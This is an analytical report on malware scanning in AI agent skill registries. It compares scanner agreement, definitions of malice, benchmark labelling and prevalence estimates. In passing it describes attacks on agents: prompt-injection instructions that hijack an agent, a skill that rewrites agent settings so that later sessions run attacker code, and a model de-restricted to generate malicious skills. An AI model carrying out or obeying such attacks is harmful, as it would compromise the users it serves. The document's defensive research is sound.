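In March, ClawScan was using a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, for at least some skills. ClawHub's *Ai Security Audit* (2026) shows that on 9 March this model rated a security-audit skill suspicious, with medium confidence, because the instructions referred to an outside threat database without explaining how the agent would reach it. By the end of May, GPT-5.5 had produced 99.6% of the verdicts in the data that Koc and colleagues released.

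OpenClaw then published the judge as an open-source tool. The tool's July guide, OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), describes the production setup as SkillSpector and static rules, with GPT-5.5 as judge. It lists VirusTotal and Tencent's A.I.G as optional additions.

ClawHub later added A.I.G to its audits. Tencent had already scanned more than 50,000 of the registry's skills with A.I.G by April, according to its *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026). OpenClaw says A.I.G supplies evidence to ClawScan but can't block a skill or issue the final verdict. The version ClawHub uses can't inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects any skill that contains them before A.I.G runs. This is sensible because it doesn't rely on another scanner to detect what A.I.G can't.

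VirusTotal's role is less clear. The newest copy of OpenClaw's documentation no longer lists it, even among the evidence ClawScan uses, and Yang and colleagues omit it from their account of ClawHub's scanners. If ClawHub has dropped VirusTotal, it has lost the scanner that flagged most of the skills ClawScan classified as malicious in May. Neither SkillSpector nor A.I.G directly replaces a service that combines antivirus verdicts.

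### How little the scanners overlap

The dataset from Koc and colleagues, *ClawHub Security Signals*, contains the latest versions of 67,453 skills as of 31 May 2026. They counted a scanner's result for a skill as positive if the status was suspicious or malicious.

| Scanner | Positive skills | Share of all skills | Positive on this scanner alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 48.7% | 26,527 |
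| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 7.7% | 1,821 |
| Static rules | 4,434 | 6.6% | 805 |

Of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one. All three scanners flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the whole collection. Koc and colleagues had expected much more overlap.

They measured the agreement between each pair with the Jaccard overlap, which is the share of skills flagged by either scanner that both flagged:

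Jaccard overlap = skills flagged by both / skills flagged by either

VirusTotal and SkillSpector both flagged 3,286 skills. At least one of them flagged 5,225 + 32,856 − 3,286 = 34,795, so their overlap is 3,286 / 34,795, or 0.094. An overlap of 1 would mean that they flagged exactly the same skills.

That was impossible here, because SkillSpector flagged more than six times as many skills as VirusTotal. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did, the overlap would have been only 5,225 / 32,856, or 0.159. The next table gives this maximum for each pair.

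| Pair | Flagged by both | Jaccard overlap | Highest possible overlap | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static rules and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 0.104 | 0.135 | 0.082 |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 0.094 | 0.159 | 0.045 |
| VirusTotal and static rules | 586 | 0.065 | 0.849 | 0.054 |

The low overlap between the static rules and SkillSpector is therefore mostly due to SkillSpector flagging far more skills. It flagged 79% of the skills that the static rules flagged, compared with 49% of all skills. This difference in volume also limits kappa, which could not have exceeded about 0.14 for this pair. The 81.9% figure has the same cause, since SkillSpector flagged nine in ten of the skills that only one scanner flagged.

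VirusTotal and the static rules give much better evidence that scanners detect different things. They flagged similar numbers of skills, and more than 4,000 could have been flagged by both, but only 586 were. If they had flagged skills independently, both would have flagged about 340 of the same ones.

Scanners also disagree on skills.sh. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) report in *Context Matters*, the workshop version of their study of repositories, that at least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the 27,111 skills that all five had examined. Of these 8,402, 6,032 were flagged by only one scanner, 1,629 by two, 540 by three, 168 by four and 33 by all five.

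GPT-5.3 and Cisco's scanner again flagged different numbers of skills. GPT-5.3 flagged 33% of the skills that Cisco's scanner flagged, while Cisco's scanner flagged 10.2% of the skills that GPT-5.3 flagged. Even the 33% is not much better than chance, since GPT-5.3 flagged 27% of all the skills.sh skills it read.

A scanner's positive rate can also change quickly. VirusTotal flagged 36% of the ClawHub skills for which Holzbauer and colleagues had its results in March, but only 8% of the skills in the data from the end of May. The skills added in between may have been much cleaner, or VirusTotal or ClawHub may have changed what counts as a positive. A user comparing audits from different months would need to know which of these happened.

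These results are evidence against a simple vote. If ClawHub had required two of its three scanners to agree, the number of flagged skills would have fallen from 35,600 to 6,447. But the counts for the 206 skills that ClawScan labeled malicious imply that at most 34 of them would still have been flagged.

### SkillSpector and the 206 malicious skills

SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of suspicious skills but only 6.8% of malicious ones, while VirusTotal flagged 12.7% of suspicious skills and 72.8% of malicious ones. Koc and colleagues treat this difference as their strongest argument for combining scanners.

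| ClawScan's verdict | Skills | SkillSpector positive | VirusTotal positive | Static rules positive | No scanner positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 32.7% | 4.4% | 3.2% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 75.3% | 12.7% | 12.0% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 6.8% | 72.8% | 12.6% | 24.3% |

They attribute this reversal to what each tool inspects. Malware sits in bundled code, which antivirus engines scan, while SkillSpector looks for excessive authority and poor disclosure.

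But 192 of the 206 malicious skills have no SkillSpector result. Koc and colleagues count a missing result as not positive, so these skills lower SkillSpector's rate as if it had examined and cleared them. SkillSpector was positive on all 14 malicious skills that do have a result. Their average risk score was 82.4, compared with 59.3 for suspicious skills.

SkillSpector's part in the reversal is therefore due entirely to the missing results. Its true rate on malicious skills could be anywhere from 6.8%, if it would have cleared all 192 missing skills, to 100%, if it would have flagged them all. The 14 scored skills point towards the upper end, but they may not be typical.

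Only about 1.5% of the other skills lack a SkillSpector result, so the missing results are clearly linked to malicious skills in particular. Koc and colleagues suggest that the evidence against these skills lay outside SkillSpector's scope. That could explain a clean result but not a missing one, since SkillSpector can scan any skill that has a SKILL.md. ClawHub adopted VirusTotal in February and SkillSpector later, so it may instead have blocked many of these skills before SkillSpector could scan them. In that case, the 6.8% would mainly reflect the order in which ClawHub adopted its scanners.

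VirusTotal's high rate has a different problem: ClawScan reads VirusTotal's result before it gives a verdict, and for most of the malicious skills it apparently had no SkillSpector result to weigh against it. The 72.8% therefore partly measures how much ClawScan relied on VirusTotal. A positive result was still far from decisive, since ClawScan rated 1,847 of VirusTotal's 5,225 positives clean and only 150 malicious.

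Only 22 of the 206 malicious skills had flags from both VirusTotal and the static rules. Koc and colleagues also describe the malicious skills as the group where scanners corroborate one another, but they base this on the 74.8% that either one flagged. No scanner flagged another 50, and ClawScan relied on other evidence such as the skill's origin and moderation history. One skill it called malicious, browse, openly offers to help agents get past CAPTCHAs and bot detection. It targets other people's websites, so an antivirus engine might well find nothing wrong with it.

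### The verdict comes from a language model

A sceptic can say that ClawHub's users now trust one language model that reads several scanners, instead of trusting one scanner. Koc and colleagues accept that ClawScan's verdicts are silver labels and that a different model could move the boundary between clean and suspicious. They also note that SkillSpector itself uses a language model, so when it agrees with ClawScan, both may be making the same mistake. This matters because, for 56.3% of suspicious skills, SkillSpector was the only scanner with a positive result.

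ClawScan reported high confidence in 87.1% of its verdicts, but without human labels nobody can tell how often those verdicts were right. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May, after ClawHub introduced VirusTotal and ClawScan. Combining signals evidently didn't stop every attack, although a miss rate can't be calculated from five cases alone.

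OpenClaw's best reply is that outsiders can inspect the published setup and run it on their own skills or on a benchmark. A researcher who finds a malicious skill on ClawHub can propose a new configuration that catches it, and the maintainers check accepted proposals against SkillTrustBench. This is much better than a secret judge, because outsiders can show where it fails. A set of human labels would make it better still. Koc and colleagues say their data include skills that people have confirmed as malicious, but they did not release those labels.

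### Disagreement does not show which scanner is right

Low overlap between the skills that two scanners flag might mean that each scanner finds attacks the other misses, or that both raise false alarms for different reasons.

The second explanation fits most flags if we go by ClawScan's verdicts, at least when the aim is to find malicious skills. ClawScan called the skill malicious in only 2.9% of VirusTotal's positives and 0.6% of the static rules' positives. The overlap figures therefore mostly reflect how scanners differ on skills that the registry doesn't consider malicious, and they are very little help in estimating how many more attacks a second scanner would find.

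Koc and colleagues reply that they set out to measure agreement, not accuracy, and that wrong verdicts can't change how often scanners agree. That is true, but OpenClaw's July guide cites their study as finding that several scanners with a judge work better than any single scanner. The study didn't test this. A test would need to run each scanner alone and then the full combination on the same skills with trusted labels, and compare recall and false-positive rates.

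Koc and colleagues suggest having people label a sample that includes a larger share of disputed cases, such as skills that only one scanner flagged. Reviewers would record each skill's purpose, behaviour, privileges and handling of secrets separately, and the registry would derive a verdict from these records. The sample would also need skills that every scanner passed. Without them, reviewers could find out which scanner was right in a dispute, but not which attacks all the scanners had missed.

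### Warnings on nearly half of all skills

SkillSpector advises against installing 45.8% of ClawHub's skills, so users may soon ignore its warnings. Yang and colleagues also used the same audit reports to calculate the share of skills with findings at each severity level.

| Scanner | Skills with usable results | At least one finding rated low or above | At least one finding rated high or above |
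|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector | 84,560 | 91.4% | 50.4% |
| A.I.G | 83,473 | 55.2% | 28.0% |

A user who reads SkillSpector's findings will see some kind of problem reported for nine out of ten skills. Adding A.I.G can't reduce the share of skills with a high-severity warning from at least one scanner, and would raise it from about 50% to 64% if the two scanners flagged skills independently. Koc and colleagues themselves cite research in which software developers routinely ignored or suppressed warnings from such tools.

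The defence is that users don't have to give every warning equal weight. OpenClaw separates a skill's risk level, which describes how much power the skill has, from its audit status (pass, review, warn or malicious), which indicates how the user should respond. A single score would mix the two. A skill that publishes posts to a user's account might have a medium risk level and a status of review, which means that it can do real damage but may not be malicious. ClawHub also hides low-confidence findings from the public summary.

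ClawScan filters out many of the warnings. Of the 35,600 skills with a positive result from at least one scanner in May, it rated 15,273 clean. But it also rated 5,383 skills suspicious or malicious when no scanner was positive. That left 25,710 skills, or 38% of the registry, outside the clean tier. At the pace of Li and colleagues' manual review, one person would need about 15 months to read them. Most of that reading is left to the people installing the skills, and Koc and colleagues did not test whether they do it.

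The kind of finding may be more useful to users than the number. SkillSpector reported dangerous code execution in 5.2% of suspicious skills and 0.7% of clean ones, a sevenfold difference. Data exfiltration, meaning that a skill sends data elsewhere, differed much less, appearing in 3.9% of suspicious skills and 2.9% of clean ones. Koc and colleagues describe it as slightly more common among clean skills, but they compare counts (1,196 against 996), and there are many more clean skills. An audit page that put dangerous code execution first and treated ordinary data transfers as background information would give users fewer urgent warnings to read. ClawHub could test such a page by checking whether users who see it install fewer of the skills that reviewers later confirm as malicious.

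## What counts as malicious, and how far the labels can be trusted

To test whether an audit page steers users away from malicious skills, ClawHub would need reviewers who agree on which skills are malicious. Researchers and registries use at least four definitions of "malicious", and a skill can be malicious under one and acceptable under another.

### Four definitions and three hard cases

- Intent to harm the user. Yang and colleagues call a skill malicious if its author designed it to compromise the person who installs it.
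- Observed harmful behaviour. Liu and colleagues list six kinds: credential theft, data exfiltration, remote execution, privilege abuse, manipulation of the agent and hidden functionality. They also require signs that the author meant it. They deliberately avoided registry policy, because neither registry they studied enforced one.
- Dangerous capability. A skill counts as malicious if it could do serious damage. Few researchers would defend this definition, but anyone who reads SkillSpector's advice against installing a skill as a verdict of malice is using it.
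- Breach of registry policy. ClawHub gives its malicious verdict to skills that it refuses to distribute, including some that pose no threat to the person installing them.

Under all the definitions, a calculator that gives a stranger control of the computer is malicious. The definitions differ on whether to include a tool for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), a skill with broader permissions than it needs, and a browser skill built to defeat bot detection.

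| Definition | Penetration-testing tool | Needlessly broad permissions | Browser skill that defeats bot detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to harm the user | Not malicious | Not malicious | Not malicious |
| Observed harmful behaviour | Not malicious if it does what it documents | Malicious only if the skill deliberately misuses them | Probably not, since it openly does what it advertises |
| Dangerous capability | Malicious | Malicious if they reach credentials or a shell | Malicious |
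| Registry policy | Depends on the registry | At most suspicious on ClawHub, as a rule | Malicious on ClawHub |

Researchers treat penetration-testing tools differently. Liu and colleagues' reviewers cleared them, while Etteib and colleagues put them in a separate category. Pandey and colleagues count them as threats, but say that whether they belong in a registry is a policy question. Yang and colleagues instruct their scanner to treat test attacks and exploit examples as non-malicious unless the skill directs an attack beyond authorised testing. The rule is sensible, but a skill's files rarely show who will run the skill or whether that person has permission.

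Broad permissions are usually a sign of carelessness. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, 770 skills pre-approved tools, and 304 of them pre-approved at least one tool that nothing in their files appeared to need. Pre-approving an unneeded tool removes confirmation prompts that might have stopped a later mistake, which makes the user less safe even if the skill's author meant no harm. Under Yang and colleagues' rule, broad permissions alone do not justify rejecting a skill.

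ClawHub rated the browser skill, browse, malicious. It offers stealth browsers and rented home internet addresses to get past bot detection. Koc and colleagues accept that the installer may not be the victim, and compare the skill to a "potentially unwanted application", Microsoft's category for programs, including evasion software, that it considers undesirable but does not class as malware. A registry can reasonably refuse to host such a skill. But if researchers use ClawHub's verdicts to score a scanner that looks for attacks on users, they will count the scanner as wrong for passing it.

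### The intent-by-harm grid

Yang and colleagues needed one definition of "malicious" for test skills from several sources, so they asked reviewers to judge intent and harm separately. Intent is whether the author designed the skill to compromise its user, and harm is whether the skill's behaviour can cause damage, regardless of intent. Reviewers' two judgements determine which of four classes each skill belongs to.

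| Intent | Harmful behaviour | No harmful behaviour found |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | Malicious |
| Uncertain | Suspicious | Suspicious |
| Legitimate | Risky | Benign |

The harm a skill does affects its class only if its intent is legitimate. A skill that tries to steal a password is malicious even if a bug stops it from working. The oura-briefing skill, which deletes files without asking, would be classed as risky if its author forgot to make it ask first. A skill with hidden or disguised instructions that have no clear purpose is classed as suspicious.

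With the grid, reviewers can classify a careless or doubtful skill without forcing it into "malicious" or "benign". They must still judge an author's intent from files, and they can reasonably differ about how much unexplained code makes that intent uncertain. The grid also leaves open whether damage to outsiders counts as harm, so the browser skill could be either risky or benign.

Yang and colleagues left risky and suspicious skills out of their scanner tests because the scanners do not clearly distinguish these classes. Excluding them makes the remaining labels more reliable but also removes many of the cases a registry would find hardest to decide.

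### Why 62 of the 157 confirmed skills lost the label

Yang and colleagues used the grid to relabel two sets of wild skills that earlier researchers had called malicious. One was the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious by running suspicious skills and reviewing the results. The other was the wild part of *MalSkillBench*, which has 193 skills after removing duplicates.

| Original set | Skills | Still malicious | Benign | Risky or suspicious |
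|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 157 | 95 (61%) | 34 (22%) | 28 (18%) |
| *MalSkillBench*, wild | 193 | 148 (77%) | 19 (10%) | 26 (13%) |

Liu and colleagues reported that their two reviewers agreed closely, but this does not show that the labels were right. The reviewers had also written the patterns that selected the skills, so their agreement shows only that they applied a shared rule consistently, which another team could do with a different rule. The registries removed every skill the team reported, but they acted on the team's own evidence, so the removals do not independently confirm the labels. Yang and colleagues report no agreement rate for their relabelling, so there is no strong reason to prefer their labels either.

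Different definitions could easily explain the 28 risky or suspicious skills. Liu and colleagues count hidden functionality, meaning capabilities that a reader could not infer from the description. Reviewers might disagree about whether such a capability was deliberately concealed or just poorly documented.

The 34 benign skills are harder to explain this way. Both teams require evidence of intent, and the grid's benign class is only for skills with legitimate intent and no harmful behaviour that the reviewers could identify. The teams therefore disagree about what these skills do or why. One team may have made mistakes, or the teams may have had different evidence. Liu and colleagues had sandbox logs, while Yang and colleagues obtained the skills' files, which would not include a program that a skill downloads when it runs. The relabelling probably reflects both different definitions and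 factual errors, and the published counts do not show which team made more errors.

The 157 labels are also not independent, because 85 of the skills come from one publisher's brand-impersonation template. The other 72 came from other publishers, so at least 23 of the 95 skills that Yang and colleagues kept as malicious must come from the template. They either split the template's near-copies between classes, or kept all 85 as malicious and rejected 62 of the other 72. In the second case, the two teams would agree on only 10 malicious skills outside that one campaign.

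The choice of labels can greatly change a scanner's score. Of 129 skills originally labeled malicious, 95 kept that label and 34 were relabeled benign. With Qwen3.6, skill-vetter flagged 83 of the 95 and, judging by its reported F1, 8 of the 34. Its recall on these skills is 71% under the original labels. Under the new labels, its recall is 87% and its FPR is 24%.

### How *MalSkillBench* builds and checks its samples

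Most of the malicious skills in *MalSkillBench*, which appeared in June 2026, are synthetic. Its developers wanted to cover attacks that are rare in registries, and they wanted evidence that each one worked. They built the samples in four steps:

1. They defined 108 types of attack by combining where the attack sits (code, instructions or both), what it does and how it is inserted. There are 15 behaviours, ranging from data theft to changing the agent's goals.
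2. For each sample, they gave a language model examples of real attacks and a popular harmless skill to use as a disguise. The examples came from 3,026 malicious Python packages and 20,961 prompt-injection texts, which are instructions written to hijack a language model. They used a version of Qwen3.5 altered so that it would not refuse. The model wrote the malicious skill and listed signs that the attack had worked, such as contact with a particular server.
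3. A coding agent used the skill in a sandbox for up to six minutes, on a task that matched the skill's advertised purpose. Monitoring tools recorded its processes, file access and network traffic.
4. A program looked for the listed signs, and a second model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether the intended behaviour had occurred. A sample passed if the program found a sign or the judge was at least 70% confident. After a failure, the first model received an explanation and tried again, up to three times.

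Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed. The evidence is strongest for the 1,914 whose attacks use code, because their effects appear in system records. A typical attack that used only code matched seven recorded signs.

The other 1,300 are attacks written purely as instructions, and most of the evidence for them is the judge's reading of the agent's reply. An attack could also pass if the agent noticed it and refused to follow it. The developers reasoned that a refusal shows the skill contains something a careful agent would recognise as malicious. A refusal supports a label based on intent, but it does not show that the attack works. The 75.8% pass rate for instruction attacks therefore includes some attacks that no agent obeyed.

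Two reviewers checked 300 of the accepted samples and agreed that all were malicious. If their judgement was sound, fewer than about 1% of the labels are wrong, at 95% confidence. But they could see the evidence that had led to each sample's acceptance, and the check included no benign skills to test whether they would reject one.

Yang and colleagues provided a less direct check when they investigated why scanners had missed attacks. They could not identify an attack in six of the skills labelled malicious. Two were synthetic *MalSkillBench* samples with no malicious content, and four were from OASB, another test collection, and contained only invisible characters. The review covered most of the malicious test skills, because ClawHub's static rules alone had missed 820 of 886. Six errors among the 643 synthetic skills is about 1%, so labels on deliberately built attacks seem far more reliable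 than labels on wild ones. One would expect this, since the person who builds an attack knows its purpose.

### 703 records but only 193 different skills

*MalSkillBench* also contains 703 wild records from 50 ClawHub accounts. Its developers started with skills named in public reports, including those from security companies. They then searched for more skills by the same accounts and recovered deleted ones from repository edit histories. This method is good for finding the rest of a known campaign but much less likely to find an attacker nobody has reported.

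The resulting collection is narrow. In 607 of the 703 records (86.3%), the skill contains instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite, as in ClawHavoc. Two accounts published 569 of the records (81%). Only 12 records involve an attack on the agent itself rather than the computer it runs on. In one of these, the skill project-init changes the agent's settings so that every later session downloads and runs the attacker's code, even if the user never opens the skill again.

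Many of the records are also copies. Yang and colleagues compared file paths and contents, ignoring the registry's own metadata, and removed 510 copies from the wild part of *MalSkillBench*, which left 193 different skills. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found 514 exact duplicates among all 3,944 of *MalSkillBench*'s malicious records. That total is close to the count for the wild part alone, so the synthetic samples seem to contain few exact copies.

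Unless exact copies are removed, a scanner's single decision, right or wrong, can count many times. Across the sources that Wang, Liu and colleagues combined, the largest group of identical malicious records had 54 members. A scanner that recognised that one skill would get credit for 54 detections. Removing exact copies doesn't fully solve the problem, since near-copies with a different name or web address remain.

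### Identical skills with opposite labels

Wang, Liu and colleagues compared the contents of skills from 13 public sources and found 34 that were labelled malicious in at least one source and benign in another. They removed all 34 from their benchmark rather than decide which label was right, because using a majority vote, the strength of the evidence or a scanner's score would have added a judgement that was not in any of the sources.

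Only three of the 34 had a benign label that Wang, Liu and colleagues considered strong. The other 31 had weaker ones, such as a clean scan. This suggests that weak benign labels cause many of the conflicts, although some of the malicious labels could be wrong too.

The 34 conflicts do not give an error rate, because a conflict can appear only when two sources contain the same skill, and most skills appear in only one. A skill can also have the same wrong label in both sources, which produces no conflict. Yang and colleagues later changed 19 skills from malicious to benign, which brings the total to 53 conflicts.

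*MaliciousSkillBench* had accepted all 157 of Liu and colleagues' skills as malicious and given those labels its highest strength rating. The 62 that Yang and colleagues no longer call malicious are less than 1% of the benchmark's 7,505 malicious skills. But they could be about 17% of the 364 distinct malicious skills it lists as found in the wild, so they matter much more for tests on real attacks.

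### Why a clean scan does not prove that a skill is benign

Benchmarks also need benign skills, and there are far too many candidates for people to read. If a benchmark instead labels skills benign because no scanner has flagged them, it will mislabel any attack that every scanner missed. When a better scanner catches that attack, its correct detection will count as a false positive.

For this reason, Wang, Liu and colleagues do not accept a clean scan as enough evidence that a skill is benign. Of 48,217 benign candidates, they accepted only 2,251 into their main collection and set the rest aside. They use separate fields for a skill's apparent intent, the strength of its label and the kind of evidence behind that label. They record a malicious verdict from ClawScan, ClawHub's automated judge, as uncertain intent with a silver label. Of the 182,699 records they collected, 93% had only silver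 labels.

*MalSkillBench* uses a weaker standard. Its 4,000 benign skills are the most downloaded on ClawHub among those that passed the registry's screening. Popular skills are a useful test because false alarms about them affect the most people, but popularity is poor evidence of safety. Pandey and colleagues found that threats showed no trend with star count on SkillsMP and fell only modestly as downloads rose on ClawHub.

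The screening also gives VirusTotal an advantage over scanners that ClawHub didn't use. ClawHub had used VirusTotal since February to decide which skills to block, so it had probably removed many of the skills that VirusTotal flagged before the developers made their collection. VirusTotal flagged only 4 of the 4,000 benign skills in that collection, but this FPR of 0.1% may be too low.

### Scoring intent and exposure separately

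Pandey and colleagues (October 2026) gave each skill two scores, to avoid treating a skill as malicious just because it is powerful. A language model read every file and reported findings, each of which counted towards only one score. The threat score measures malicious intent, with thresholds of 0.50 for suspicious and 0.70 for malicious. The exposure score, from 0 to 10, measures how much damage the skill could do with the access it has. They also ran nearly all the skills in a sandbox, whether or not the files looked suspicious.

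The table shows both results for the 6,309 skills they sampled from SkillsMP and ClawHub.

| Exposure level | Benign verdict | Suspicious verdict | Malicious verdict | Share with a benign verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,658 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Medium | 1,007 | 23 | 0 | 98% |
| High | 745 | 75 | 52 | 85% |
| Critical | 561 | 34 | 154 | 75% |
| All levels | 5,971 | 132 | 206 | 95% |

Of the 1,621 skills with high or critical exposure, 1,306 (81%) had a benign verdict. If those verdicts are right, a registry that defined malice as dangerous capability would mislabel about four in five of them. The registry might still want to warn users about the benign ones, because a benign skill with access to credentials can do great damage if it has a bug or someone later takes over its repository.

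All the suspicious and malicious skills had at least medium exposure, so a registry with few reviewers could reasonably start with skills at that level or above, but it shouldn't ignore the rest. An instruction that makes an agent recommend one company's products needs no access to files or passwords, so its exposure score is low, and a model looking for attacks might overlook it for the same reason.

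The threat score also measures intent less reliably than its definition suggests. About a third of the 345 skills with any sign of a threat matched the pattern for offensive security tools. Many of these may be openly described tools that are not intended to harm the person who installs them. Excluding every skill that matched this pattern would leave roughly 230.

Reviewers read every file in 140 randomly chosen skills that the system had labeled benign and found no threats. At 95% confidence, this means the system missed threats in at most about 2.1% of the skills it labeled benign. This is strong evidence that most of these labels are right, but the system could still have missed threats in up to about 125 skills, compared with the 338 it flagged.

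The study has no comparable check on the flagged skills, because the human review of them was unfinished, and it gives no precision figure. When the researchers rescanned 89 skills, 84% received the same verdict. Metano Labs, where three of the five authors work, built the scanner. The researchers have not released the skills or the individual verdicts, so outsiders can't easily test the labels.

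### What would settle the disagreement

Koc and colleagues propose recording separate facts about each disputed skill before deriving a verdict, which could keep disputes about facts apart from disputes about policy. Reviewers could agree that the browser skill evades bot detection, says so openly and does not attack its user, even if one registry then bans it and another allows it.

Koc and colleagues also want to publish how often the reviewers disagree. *MalSkillBench*'s reviewers discussed each disagreement about a wild skill's label until they agreed, which makes the dataset tidy but hides the difficult cases. Etteib and colleagues reported how many flagged skills their reviewers could not agree on, which is more informative. Koc and colleagues describe their proposal as future work and have not committed to doing it.

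The 762 skills that Liu and colleagues reviewed by hand would be a good place to start measuring how well reviewers agree. Yang and colleagues relabelled only the 157 that Liu and colleagues had called malicious, so kappa can't measure agreement between the two teams. Because Liu and colleagues gave all 157 the same label, observed and chance agreement are both 61% and kappa is zero, however good either team's judgement was. New reviewers would also need to label the 605 skills that Liu and colleagues did not call malicious, without seeing the earlier verdicts.

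At the pace of Li and colleagues' manual review, one person could label all 762 in about two weeks, although judging intent may well take longer. The reviewers would need the sandbox logs as well as the files. If they agreed about what a skill did but gave different verdicts, they would be using different definitions of malicious, and a registry could choose which one to enforce. Disagreements about what a skill did could be checked by running it again.

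## How common malicious skills are

Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from under 0.2% to nearly 47%, mostly because researchers counted different things, on different registries, at different times. Disagreement over labels explains little of the spread. When Yang and colleagues relabelled the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious, they still judged 95 to be malicious, which would lower that study's rate from 0.16% to 0.10%.

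Two of the higher figures come from broad security surveys. The security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills that ClawHub had hosted by 3 February and found a critical security issue in 534 of them; people confirmed that 76 were malicious (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, 2026). *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports that automated detection found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP.

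| Study | Registry | Date | Skills examined | What the study counted | Who or what confirmed it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etteib and colleagues | LobeHub, ClawHub, skills.sh | published June 2026 | 134,934 | 131 malicious skills | two reviewers | 0.10% |
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest, SkillsMP | January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 malicious skills | sandbox and two reviewers | 0.16% |
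| Wang and colleagues | seven registries | March 2026 | 150,108 | 400 malicious skills | two reviewers | 0.27% |
| Koc and colleagues | ClawHub | 31 May 2026 | 67,453 | 206 malicious verdicts | LLM judge only | 0.31% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub | 3 February 2026 | 3,984 | 76 malicious skills | people, for some of the flags | 1.9% |
| Pandey and colleagues | SkillsMP, ClawHub | published October 2026 | 6,309 | 206 malicious verdicts | language model only | 3.3% |
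| Koi | ClawHub | early February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 malicious skills | one researcher | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub | 3 February 2026 | 3,984 | 534 skills with a critical issue | scanner only | 13.4% |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | skills.rest, SkillsMP | published January 2026 | 31,132 | skills with a vulnerability | automated detection only | 26.1% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | ClawHub | March 2026 | 16,755 collected | skills flagged by ClawHub's scanners | nobody | 46.8% |

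### Flaws and flags counted as malice

*Agent Skills in the Wild* and Liu and colleagues drew on the same two registries at about the same time, but their rates differ by a factor of about 160. The 26.1% in *Agent Skills in the Wild* is the share of skills with a vulnerability, which is a weakness that an attacker could exploit. Honest programmers can easily leave vulnerabilities in their skills, so the figure includes skills by careless authors as well as hostile ones, and the automated detection could not distinguish between the two.

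Snyk's own publicity also conflated security flaws with malicious payloads. Snyk (2026) announced "1467 Malicious Payloads" in the headline of a post, but 1,467 is the number of skills with a security flaw of any severity, such as a password left in the text. The post itself reports 76 confirmed malicious payloads. Wang and colleagues later cited Snyk for 1,467 malicious payloads, about 19 times the confirmed number.

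The 46.8% figure is the share of skills that ClawHub's scanners flagged as suspicious or worse, and Holzbauer and colleagues cite it as a sign of false alarms. Counting suspicious skills together with malicious ones can make a rate much higher. In a crawl of 65,175 ClawHub listings on 22 June, Xiong and Zhang found that VirusTotal had labelled 210 malicious and 4,643 suspicious. The malicious listings were about 0.3% of the registry, and the two groups together were about 7%.

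The reported share also depends on which skills are counted. Li and colleagues studied accidental flaws and excluded malware. They found 1,555 ClawHub skills that relied on outside software with a known vulnerability. These were 49.6% of the 3,128 skills whose software versions they could determine, but only 3.2% of the 48,682 in the registry. An agent's input could reach the vulnerable code in only 47 skills, or 0.1% of the registry.

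*SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats Cisco's claim that attackers had planted over 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, "roughly 20% of the registry". Koi counted 824 when ClawHub held more than 10,700 skills, which is at most 7.7%. For 800 skills to be 20%, the registry would have to hold about 4,000, so someone may have divided a new count by an old registry size.

### One campaign, hundreds of copies

A single attacker can publish the same skill hundreds of times under different names. Koi sorted its 341 malicious skills into four groups: 335 from the ClawHavoc campaign, three that told users to install a fake login program, two with the same back door, and one that stole credentials. In the January data, 85 of the 136 malicious skills on SkillsMP came from one publisher's template. The table shows the rates with each of these groups counted once.

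| Collection | Counting every malicious skill | Counting each group of copies once |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub, February (Koi) | 341 / 2,857 = 11.9% | 4 / 2,857 = 0.14% |
| SkillsMP, January (Liu and colleagues) | 136 / 73,193 = 0.19% | 52 / 73,193 = 0.07% |
| skills.rest, January (Liu and colleagues) | 21 / 25,187 = 0.08% | 21 / 25,187 = 0.08% |

ClawHub's rate of malicious content was 64 times SkillsMP's when counting individual skills, but only twice as high when counting campaigns. Counting campaigns also reverses the order of SkillsMP and the third registry, because SkillsMP's higher rate by skill came entirely from one publisher.

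Removing exact copies alone can greatly reduce the count of malicious skills. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 publicly reported malicious skills from ClawHub's archive, but only 100 remained after they removed duplicate files.

These campaign rates are slightly too low because their denominators still include copies of harmless skills. Li and colleagues found 2,538 groups of near-identical skills on ClawHub, and about a fifth of these groups contained copies by different authors. A fair rate would also merge the harmless copies.

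A registry planning its workload should count malicious skills, because every copy can infect someone and may need a reviewer's attention. Counting campaigns is better for estimating how many different attacks a scanner has to recognise, because one rule may catch all the copies of a template.

### Different registries, and skills that come and go

The share of malicious skills differs between registries even when the screening method is the same. Wang and colleagues used one scanner and one team of reviewers on seven registries. Dividing their confirmed cases by the entries collected from each registry gives 0.61% for ClawHub (230 of 37,858), 0.60% for skills.rest, 0.32% for SkillsMP and 0.02% for skills.sh (7 of 30,789). An average over several registries may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate in any one of them.

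The result for skills.rest is also about seven times the registry's January rate. The two teams collected different sets of skills and used different methods, so the difference doesn't show that malicious skills became more common on skills.rest.

ClawHub's high rates date from its first weeks. The security company Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in that period carried malicious payloads, as cited by Unit 42. According to Tencent, ClawHub then introduced security checks and removed the ClawHavoc skills. This clean-up probably explains much of the fall from 11.9% in February to 0.61% in March, although the second scan may also have missed more malicious skills.

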